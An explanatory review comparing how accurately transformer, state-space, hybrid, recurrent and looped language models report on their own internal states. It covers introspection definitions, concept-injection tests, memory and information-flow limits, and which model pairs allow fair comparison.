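# Comparing introspective accuracy across transformer, recurrent and state-space language models

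## What is being compared, and what counts as an accurate self-report?

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the words so far. Chatbots built on these models can also answer questions about themselves, such as how sure they are of an answer or what they would have said to a different question. Researchers have spent several years studying whether these replies reflect what happens inside the model, and they use the word introspection for replies that are accurate because they depend on what happens there. Nearly all their evidence comes from transformers, the network design behind most current chatbots. Other designs now perform about as well, but they store and process text differently enough that findings about transformers may not apply to them.

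Suppose a researcher has a transformer and a state-space model, which carries information from earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory, and the two score alike on ordinary benchmarks. In half of her trials, she adds a pattern that represents the concept "volcano" to each model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text). In the other half she adds nothing. Each time, she asks both models whether they notice an unexpected thought and what they are "thinking about". Because she knows what she added, she can mark every reply right or wrong. If the transformer answers more of the trials correctly, does the design of the network explain the gap?

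It is realistic to assume that models with different architectures can be equally skilled. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. The best state-space model scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than the transformer on a set of standard language tasks.

### How each design arrives at the next token

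All the designs start and end in the same way. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. A stack of layers transforms those numbers, and a final step turns the result at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The designs differ in how their layers use information from earlier tokens.

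In a transformer, every token position has a residual stream, a running vector that begins as the token's embedding and that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have written so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If $z_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

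$$z_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f_\ell$ from a feed-forward network that works on each position by itself. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which gives each vocabulary token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed copy of the average to the current position's stream. For example, a head processing the word "it" can fetch information from a noun forty words back.

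The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the program stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. It gains an entry in every attention layer with each new token, which makes it large. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give sizes for a single layer in the configuration of Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. A text of 32,000 tokens fills 512 mebibytes with standard attention, or 128 if the heads share keys and values in groups. (Olmo 3 7B, the version with seven billion parameters, saves further memory: three-quarters of its layers look back over a window of 4,096 tokens only.)

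Recurrent models keep no such record. Each recurrent layer holds a recurrent state, a block of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at every token. Older recurrent networks passed the state through a nonlinear function at each step, which forced training to crawl through a text one token at a time. State-space models keep the update linear, so a training program can work on many tokens at once. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced the Mamba-2 design, write it as

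$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous token. $A_t$ sets how much of that old state is kept, and $B_t$ sets where and how strongly the new input enters. The sum of these two terms is the new state, $h_t$. $C_t$ then selects what the layer passes on as its output, $y_t$. The subscripts on $A$, $B$ and $C$ show that their values can change from token to token. A Mamba layer computes them from its current input, so it can keep its state steady through unimportant tokens and discard old information when something important arrives.

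In Mamba-2, $A_t$ amounts to a single number between 0 and 1 for each head. If it stays at 0.9, a token's contribution to the state shrinks to about 35 percent of its original size after ten more tokens and to half a percent after fifty. At 0.99, about 60 percent remains after fifty. The state does not store each token's contribution separately. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), a technical description of software for running such layers on graphics processors, describes the state of a closely related layer type as a key-value cache compressed into one matrix. The layer stores each value under its key and retrieves it with a query, but the matrix has limited capacity.

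A state-space layer otherwise fits into a model the same way an attention layer does. It reads from a residual stream and adds its output back, so the researcher can add the volcano pattern to that stream in either model. Mamba-3, at 1.5 billion parameters, is a recent state-space model built this way.

Hybrid models stack both kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid 7B, which Merrill and colleagues built as a counterpart to Olmo 3 7B, repeats a group of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which adjusts what the state already holds under a key before writing a new value there. Each stores about one mebibyte, however long the text grows. The attention layers still keep a cache and can go back to individual tokens. Hybrids vary widely, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architectures of open models, finds the ratio of layers more informative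 than the label. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one pattern as Olmo Hybrid, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and only six attention layers.

Looped transformers keep attention and the key-value cache, but they send the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before they predict a token. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes the design in three steps. An input stage produces a starting state $z_0$, a shared block $F$ updates it $r$ times by the rule $z_{i+1} = F(z_i)$, and an output stage turns $z_r$ into a prediction. The parameters of $F$ are the same in every loop.

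Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times. After each loop, the output stage can produce a prediction, and a small learned gate estimates whether to stop. Another looped model, Huginn, repeats only a four-layer core and keeps separate layers for input and output.

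Papers on looped models such as Ouro often use the terms "recurrent depth" and "recurrent steps", which can be confused with Mamba's recurrence. Mamba makes one update per token as it moves along the text, while Ouro makes one update per loop while processing a single token.

### What researchers mean by introspection

The least demanding definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes a state or mechanism inside the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. In one of the conversations they use to test the definition, a Google Gemini model writes a short poem about elephants and then describes its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, and imitation of the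 many human accounts of writing in its training data explains the description better than any link to what the network did, so Comșa and Shanahan don't count it as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan accept a different example of introspection. They had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model, controls how randomly the program picks each token. Gemini correctly answered LOW after writing at a low temperature that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth. It also correctly answered HIGH after a high temperature produced a line about hordes stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents". The model did not always succeed. In this example, the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the model's judgment.

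*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the study behind the volcano-style experiment, sets a stricter standard with four criteria, including accuracy and grounding. A description is *accurate* if it is true, and *grounded* if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a transformer calls itself a transformer because it learned that sentence in training, its report is accurate but ungrounded, since a Mamba model that had learned the same sentence would make the same claim falsely.

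*Internality* means that the state influences the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The temperature report fails this criterion because the model gets its evidence from its own sentence. Experimenters can enforce internality by design. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores only the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything it could read back.

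Lindsey's last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. If someone stimulates a network so that the word "love" becomes likely, and then asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because that word now has the highest probability. The sentence is true and the stimulated state caused it, yet the network need not have represented the fact that it had a thought about love at any point before the last word. To meet the criterion, it must represent that fact before or while it produces the report. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models do so, from asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought at all, since making "love" more likely does not by itself make the model answer "yes".

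A further requirement is that the model have better access to its own states than an outsider does. People have this kind of privileged access to their own hunger because they feel it, while others have to infer it from their behavior. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare the temperature report to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer measurement taken overnight, and announces a fever. The patient is right, and the fever caused the announcement, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

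Gemini's report on its elephant sentence is the same kind of case. Any reader can see that the line about quivering scents is odd and guess that the temperature was high. When Song and colleagues reran the task on newer models, models judged their own sentences no better than other models did. The report that Comșa and Shanahan accept therefore gives no sign of privileged access.

Researchers disagree about how much an outside observer may know in a test of introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data, does not. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) gives M2 the same resources as M1 for training and answering, along with M1's inputs and outputs. The difference matters if a model answers a question about itself by silently simulating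 the situation and reporting the result. Binder and colleagues regard such self-simulation as a natural way for introspection to work. Li's definition is meant to exclude it because M2 could run the same simulations of M1 and do equally well.

A test can seem to require privileged access when it does not. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a design in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better, so the labels could be predicted from the text alone.

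Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access, even when a test establishes it, is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. All of a network's behavior depends on its hidden states, so a report can depend on them without being introspective. For example, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever those states grew unusually large would detect many interventions without monitoring any state as its own. Meeting this objection, like meeting Lindsey's fourth criterion, requires evidence about the mechanism, which accuracy alone cannot provide.

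A comparison of architectures still has to start from counts of right answers, and a middle standard works best for this. Introspective accuracy is how often a model's report about its own state or behaviour is true and caused by that state, beyond what anyone could infer from the text alone. Privileged access is the advantage a model has in describing itself over an outside observer with the same text and similar knowledge. Raw scores can mislead about both. Suppose a transformer and a state-space model each describe themselves correctly in 60 trials out of 100, while an outside observer gets 55 right about the transformer and 30 about the state-space model. The models' scores are equal, but the state-space model has a much larger advantage over the observer. Whether any model has such an advantage is still disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the wider field,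 calls the results mixed.

### Three tests and where their true answers come from

In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector for a concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything (detection) and what the concept is (identification). Its answers are accurate if they match the researcher's record of whether she injected a vector and which one.

In self-prediction, a model predicts a property of its own response to a prompt, such as whether the next number it would write in a series is even or odd. The prediction is accurate if it matches what the same model does when given the prompt in a separate conversation.

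A confidence report is the probability a model assigns to its answer to a question being correct. The model may state this probability, or researchers may elicit it in some other way. The ground truth for this report is whether the answer was correct.

These answer keys differ in how much they depend on the model's internal state. An injected vector is part of one network's state at one moment, and the prompt contains no information about it. Correctness depends on the question as much as on the model, and hard questions tend to be hard for every model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's difficulty estimates predict another model's performance about as well as they predict its own. A state-space model that reports its confidence more accurately than a transformer might therefore just be better at judging how hard questions are.

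None of the three tests bears on whether a model has experiences. A correct "volcano" would show that a state inside the network influenced a sentence, whether or not the network experienced anything. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside, and Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal" rather than "mental" states so that their definition does not presuppose consciousness. Binder and colleagues speculate that an introspective model might one day provide evidence about its own feelings, but they tested forecasts of things like the second character of a reply.

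Many of these studies use probes alongside the models' own reports. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the vector for "volcano" is present. The usual linear form is $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the information is readable at that place in the network, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, points out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. This risk grows with the power of the probe, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses.

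Probes help show whether a model lost a concept or failed to report it. If a probe finds "volcano" in the state-space model's recurrent state while the model reports nothing unusual, the concept was still there to report. If the probe finds nothing, the concept may have been lost, or the probe may have been too simple to find it.

The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For confidence reports, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of confidence ratings from 33 models, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if a model reports confidences of 90, 80 and 60 percent on three right answers and 70 and 50 percent on two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the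 six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Researchers can score detection in the same way, with injected and untouched trials in place of right and wrong answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that gives 99 percent confidence to every correct answer and 98 percent to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it is far too confident in its wrong answers. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, needs a separate measure, and two architectures can match on either measure and differ on the other.

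## Why might architecture affect what a model can report about itself?

For a model to report an internal state in text, that state has to influence the layers that produce the words. Whether it can depends on which connections lead out from where the state forms and how much of it remains when the model answers. Architecture fixes the connections and limits the storage, while training determines how the network uses them.

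### Where a state can travel

Suppose a four-layer transformer processes three tokens, and the output of layer 2 at the first token represents "volcano", either because of the text or because a researcher added a vector for that concept. The grid shows which parts of the network this output can influence through internal connections.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | reached | reached | reached |
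| Layer 3 | reached | reached | reached |
| Layer 2 | **state forms here** | not reached | not reached |
| Layer 1 | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Attention in layer 3 reads what layer 2 produced at the current token and at all earlier ones, so the state spreads to higher layers and later tokens but never to lower layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe the same pattern: each block receives input only from lower blocks, at the same token or earlier ones. Layers 1 and 2 therefore process the second token as if the volcano state had never formed. The state can reach them only if the model writes a word that reflects it, because that word enters the network as the next token's embedding. This can't happen while the model is reading a prompt that someone else wrote.

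Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation about a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said the bank very likely had a cash machine. In their diagram of the error, the network does not interpret "bank" as a river bank until the sixth block, so blocks one to five process the question about the cash machine without that interpretation.

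Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested the idea by intervening on transformers. They used questions that require two facts in sequence, such as the capital of a certain singer's birth country. The early layers found the country, and the later layers used it to look up the capital. The researchers suspected that some failures occurred because the country emerged too late, at layers that no longer held the second fact. So they copied the representation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which often produced the right answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that the copying makes up for weak recall in the early layers. On either account, early layers can make good use of content they don't normally receive.

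A self-report may similarly take two steps, with the network first forming a state and then applying what it has learned about describing states. If the second step relies on layers below the one where the state formed, the model cannot report the state until it has generated some text.

State-space models share this limit, even though they are recurrent. Layer 2 of such a model carries its recurrent state from token to token, but that state is only a scaled sum of what layer 1 passed up. Layer 2's output reaches only layer 3 and above, as in the grid. Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof that state-space models with linear updates can express no more than an ordinary transformer.

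That proof does not apply to some linear layers. Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers multiply the old content stored under a key by $\alpha(1-2\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. When $\beta$ exceeds one half, the factor is negative and the layer flips the sign of that content. Merrill and colleagues chose this version because it can track changing states that transformers cannot, such as whether a long string has contained an odd or even number of ones. Even so, these layers pass no information to the layers below them.

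A nonlinear recurrent layer uses its output from the previous token when it processes the next one. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the best-known older design, the gates that control what the layer keeps depend on this output as well as the new input. What layer 2 computed at token 1 can therefore change how layer 2 processes tokens 2 and 3. In an ordinary stack of LSTM layers, layer 1 still receives nothing from the layers above it.

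Looped transformers come closer to re-reading their own processing. When a four-layer block runs four times, layer 1 in the second loop receives what layer 4 computed in the first, so a mechanism in layer 1 can run again on a state that formed above it. This holds only within a single token. The looped block is equivalent to a 16-layer transformer with repeated weights, and the grid applies to all 16 layers, so the first loop at token 2 cannot read the last loop at token 1. Mozer and colleagues conclude that depth still limits the flow of state in looped models.

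A few designs, such as the feedback transformer, send activity from deep layers at one token to shallow layers at the next. They train more slowly than mainstream language models because they have to finish processing one token before starting the next.

### How much of an earlier state survives

Transformers and state-space models differ more in what higher layers can recover from earlier tokens. The following counts use the dimensions that Merrill and colleagues give for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. An attention layer with 32 key-value heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per head, so every token adds $2 \times 32 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ numbers. A Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, each with a 96 by 192 matrix, so it stores $30 \times 96 \times 192 = 552{,}960$ numbers however long the context is.

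| Tokens read | Attention layer | Gated DeltaNet layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,192,000 | 552,960 | 15 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 81,920,000 | 552,960 | 148 to 1 |

The attention layer stores more numbers than the recurrent one after 68 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the recurrent layer stores about 55 numbers for each token it has read, while the attention layer stores 8,192. Attention with a sliding window also has a maximum size. With the same heads and a window of 4,096 tokens, the layer stores at most about 33.6 million numbers and drops those for older tokens.

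On some tasks, though not necessarily all, differences in storage clearly produce differences in recall. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024), models read a string of up to 400 symbols followed by a position, and had to return the symbol at that position. Wider Mamba models did better than narrow ones, but a Mamba of width 1,024 still did much worse than a one-layer transformer of width 64.

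State size is also not the only obstacle. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, asked two Mamba-2 models with seven to eight billion parameters to find one person's number in a phonebook. They gave the name before the phonebook, so the models had to remember only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. When the researchers put a marker word in front of the right entry, one model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled.

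This happens because each layer computes its gate, which sets how strongly a token enters the recurrent state, only from that token's representation at that depth. When the requested entry carried the marker, probes could distinguish it from the others within one or two layers. Without the marker, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates lagged by several more. By then, many of the layers that mattered for storage had already made their updates. Yarden and colleagues confirmed the cause by copying gate values from the marked run into the unmarked one for only the phone number's ten tokens, which raised accuracy almost to the marked level.

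Phone numbers are text, not internal states, so applying this result to self-reports is an inference, though a natural one. If someone asks a model what it was "thinking" three paragraphs ago, nothing at the time marked that state as worth keeping. A transformer can search its cache after the question is asked, while a state-space model has to rely on the information its gates retained. Both should therefore report on the current token about equally accurately, but the state-space model's reports about earlier states should get worse as more text comes between the state and the question.

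Hybrids may avoid most of this loss. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method for extending their context. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, with 95.8 to Olmo Hybrid's 92.8. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers replaced sliding-window layers, and its remaining attention layers could still attend to all the preceding text, so the result shows little about models without attention.

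### The case that architecture matters little

The points above concern what an architecture permits a model to do. A trained model may use only a small part of that capacity, and models with different architectures may use it in much the same way.

In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models of five architectures on formal tasks. In Parity, the model reads zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads brackets and tracks how many are open. Jiang then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the correct answer. The scores below are averages over four training runs, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

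| Architecture | Parity, layer 1 | Parity, layer 3 | Dyck, layer 1 | Dyck, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Jiang described the pattern as a reversal. On Parity, the answer becomes readable abruptly in the last layer of Mamba and the LSTM, but gradually across the transformer's layers. On Dyck, it becomes readable almost immediately in the transformer and later in the other two. The contrast is not this clean, since individual transformers scored anywhere from 0.27 to 0.95 at layer 3 on Parity. But for every architecture, changing the task moves the layer-1 score more than any change of architecture does within a single task. A claim such as "Mamba keeps its state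 in the late layers" would be true for only one of the two tasks.

Jiang first attributed the reversal to the kind of computation each task requires. To test that theory, Jiang wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training any models on them. None of the predictions held for both transformers and Mamba, and Jiang dropped the theory in a revised version of the paper.

In a more telling experiment in the revision, Jiang trained models on identical bracket strings, some to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others to predict the number of open brackets. Jiang then used a probe to decode the bracket type from layer 3, where guessing would score 0.50. The probe scored 0.96 for transformers and 0.80 for Mamba when the models were trained to predict type, but only 0.54 and 0.50 when they were trained to predict the number. The prediction target made more difference than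 the architecture did. If self-reports work the same way, training should matter most, and post-training does appear to elicit the detection of injected concepts in transformers.

Jiang also found a false architecture effect. In an initial comparison at 1.4 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.81 on a Mamba model and near chance on Pythia, a transformer, but the two models also differed in accuracy on the task itself. When Jiang compared them at matched accuracy, the probe scored 0.84 to 0.86 on Pythia and 0.85 to 0.87 on Mamba.

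Larger pretrained models retrieve facts in partly similar ways. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used 672 statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", which all their models completed correctly. In a transformer, researchers can cut the link between two tokens by setting an attention weight to zero. Mamba has no such weights, but its update is linear, so token $j$ contributes to the output at token $i$ with a weight that can be written out:

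$$C_i^\top A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$$

Endy and colleagues set these weights to zero across nine neighboring layers at a time. In GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, blocking the path from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later-middle layers made the correct answer much less likely. But GPT-2 depended on the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in late ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the text. Tests on Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families, showed a pattern that the transformers shared and that differed from Mamba's.

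The networks seem more alike in the concepts they represent than in how they move information between tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. For every Pythia feature, it found the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it best. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on one Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. Complex features usually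 correlated between 0.3 and 0.8, and a representation of the model's own state would presumably be complex.

Other feature comparisons are weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, count 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features as aligned with features of a smaller Pythia model. They score each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which either is. No pair scored above 0.41, and they chose the 0.35 threshold for "aligned" after seeing the scores, without comparing against random pairs. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) suggests less overlap. It reports that Mamba and transformer circuits have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in function, and that 5 percent of features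 are transferable.

Models that perform similarly can also work differently. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read 32 pairs of symbols and then recall the partner of one of them. At the largest size, transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100 percent and Mamba 90 percent. The researchers then corrupted the first symbol of the relevant pair and restored the original activations at one position at a time, just before the second layer. The transformer recovered the right answer when they restored the activations at the pair's second symbol, where it had stored the link. Mamba recovered only when they restored them at the final question. By then, its first layer had already linked the pair and retrieved the answer. Two models could likewise give equally accurate self-reports by different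 means, and the same intervention at the same token could affect only one of them.

### What each view predicts

If the accuracy of a model's self-reports is limited by how information flows through its architecture, it should depend on where a state forms and how long ago it formed. If accuracy depends mainly on training, models with the same training should report equally well regardless of architecture, and two transformers with different post-training could differ more than a transformer and a Mamba model.

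| Family | If information paths set the limit | If training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Reports on old states stay accurate while the cache holds them, but states that form above the reporting layers go unreported | Accuracy follows post-training, even with the layers and cache unchanged |
| State-space model | Equal to a transformer on the current token, worse as more text intervenes | Equal to a transformer with the same training, at any distance |
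| Hybrid | Close to a transformer if attention layers sit above the state, worse as they become fewer | The ratio of attention to recurrent layers makes no difference |
| Nonlinear recurrent model | Loses old states as a state-space model does, but reports running states such as counts better | No advantage on running states |
| Looped transformer | Later loops can report what earlier loops computed at the same token, with no such gain for earlier tokens | Extra loops help only if training has taught the model to use them for reports |

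The best way to distinguish the two views is to vary how much text separates the state from the question about it. If a transformer and a state-space model differ in introspective accuracy from the first token, any difference in their training could be the cause, whereas a gap that starts near zero and widens as text accumulates would suggest that memory is the cause. For looped models, the corresponding test compares loops of a single model, as experiments on Ouro and Huginn have begun to do.

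## Which models are similar enough to compare fairly?

Falcon Mamba 7B, a state-space model, and Qwen 3 8B, a transformer, are close in size but were trained very differently. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Falcon Mamba on about 6 trillion. Merrill and colleagues estimate that Qwen 3 took about seven times as much computation to train. The companies also chose different training texts. If Qwen 3 described its own states more accurately on the same test, a researcher couldn't tell whether attention, the extra training or the choice of texts was responsible.

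Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in architecture. Merrill and colleagues ran several base models on the same benchmarks. A base model has not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The scores are percentages.

| | Qwen 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer | Hybrid |
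| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 6 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 76.7 | 59.7 | 64.6 |
| BigBench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks | 76.5 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepMind Math | 47.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

Olmo Hybrid scores lower than Qwen 3 on science questions but higher than Olmo 3, so whether transformers appear better or worse depends on which one is used for the comparison. The two transformers are 17 points apart, more than three times the gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.

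Models can also differ in post-training, which directly affects self-reports. Macar and colleagues have traced transformers' detection of injected concepts to post-training, which also teaches a model how to talk about itself. If a company trains its chatbot to deny having thoughts, the chatbot may answer "no" when a researcher asks about an injected thought, even if the network could have detected it. Baseline labels also need checking, since one study of looped models mislabels its Qwen baseline.

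### The capability floor

Lindsey tells the model in the prompt that someone may have injected "thoughts" into its activations, then asks about them. To do well, a model has to understand this odd premise, stick to it, and answer in a form that a grader can mark. A model that can't do these things may answer "no" every time, or "yes" every time, regardless of what happens inside it. The capability floor is the level of general skill below which a model's score doesn't measure introspection.

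A floor effect, where a model scores near chance, can look like an effect of architecture. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about eight billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then tested all three on the MMLU exam in two formats. In the usual format, the prompt lists four answers labeled A to D and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Both scores below come from prompts with five worked examples, and guessing would give a score of 25.

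| | Lettered answers | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Mamba | 28.0 | 39.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 38.2 |

The state-space models had learned about as much as the transformer but could hardly answer by giving the letter of a choice. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that these models have trouble routing the content of each answer into a single token, which attention does well. More training mostly solved the problem. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, a new Mamba-2 model scored 48.7 with lettered answers and a new transformer scored 50.1.

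If a researcher had given the earlier models a self-prediction test with the options "(A) even" and "(B) odd", the transformer would probably have scored higher, and she might have concluded that it was better at introspection. Falcon Mamba may have a similar problem with code. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, it solved 0.1 percent of the HumanEval programming problems in Python but 15.7 percent of the same problems translated into other programming languages. A model that could not program would presumably have failed at both, so the format of the Python test is a more likely cause of the low Python score.

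Prompt wording also affects scores, and the effect may be larger for some architectures. When Waleffe and colleagues made small changes to the prompt for one question-answering task, their hybrid's score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2, while the transformer's stayed between 15.3 and 17.7. They note that the benchmark's prompts had been optimized for transformers. Most introspection prompts have been too, because researchers developed them on transformers. A fair comparison would try several wordings on every model and choose among them using trials that don't count toward the final score.

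A control question helps to check whether a model can handle this kind of question at all. The researcher can put the word "volcano" into an ordinary passage where it doesn't belong, then ask whether the passage contains an out-of-place word and what it is. This question has the same form as the one about an injected thought, but its answer is in the text. If a state-space model passes the control and fails the injection test, trouble with the format is not a good explanation for the failure. If it fails both, the researcher has learned nothing about its introspection.

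Researchers who want to know about introspection have good reason to match models on skill as well as training. A gap that comes from misread questions is not evidence about access to internal states, and here it nearly vanished when the same designs were trained for longer. But if attention is what lets a model handle lettered answers, matching on skill leaves out part of architecture's effect. Someone choosing a model for its reliable self-reports would want to know the whole difference, including the part due to general skill.

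### The pairs that exist

A few groups have trained models of different architectures on the same or nearly the same text. Where the table lists several sizes or availabilities, they are in the same order as the models.

| Models | Parameters | Training text | Post-training | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | 6.8 and 7.0 billion | About 6 trillion tokens each, different mixes | Nearly the same through two kinds of fine-tuning; reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 only | Both |
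| Nvidia's transformer, Mamba-2 and hybrid | 8.5, 8.2 and 8.7 billion | Same 3.5 trillion tokens | None | Mamba-2 and hybrid; unclear for the transformer |
| Nemotron-T and Nemotron-H | 8 billion each | Same 15 trillion tokens | Hybrid only | Hybrid |
| Granite 4.0 Micro and H-Micro | About 3 billion each | One corpus for the family | Instruction-tuned | Both |
| Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 | 2.78, 2.77 and 2.98 billion at the largest size compared | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | None | All |
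| OLMo-2-1B, with and without loops | About 1 billion | Same start, then the same 50 billion tokens in the same order | None | The original OLMo-2-1B |
| Small Olmo-style models | 60 million to 1 billion | Identical | None | Not on the Olmo Hybrid release list |

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are the most useful pair for questions in plain language, because both are public and have versions that can chat. Merrill and colleagues estimate that training each model took $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations.

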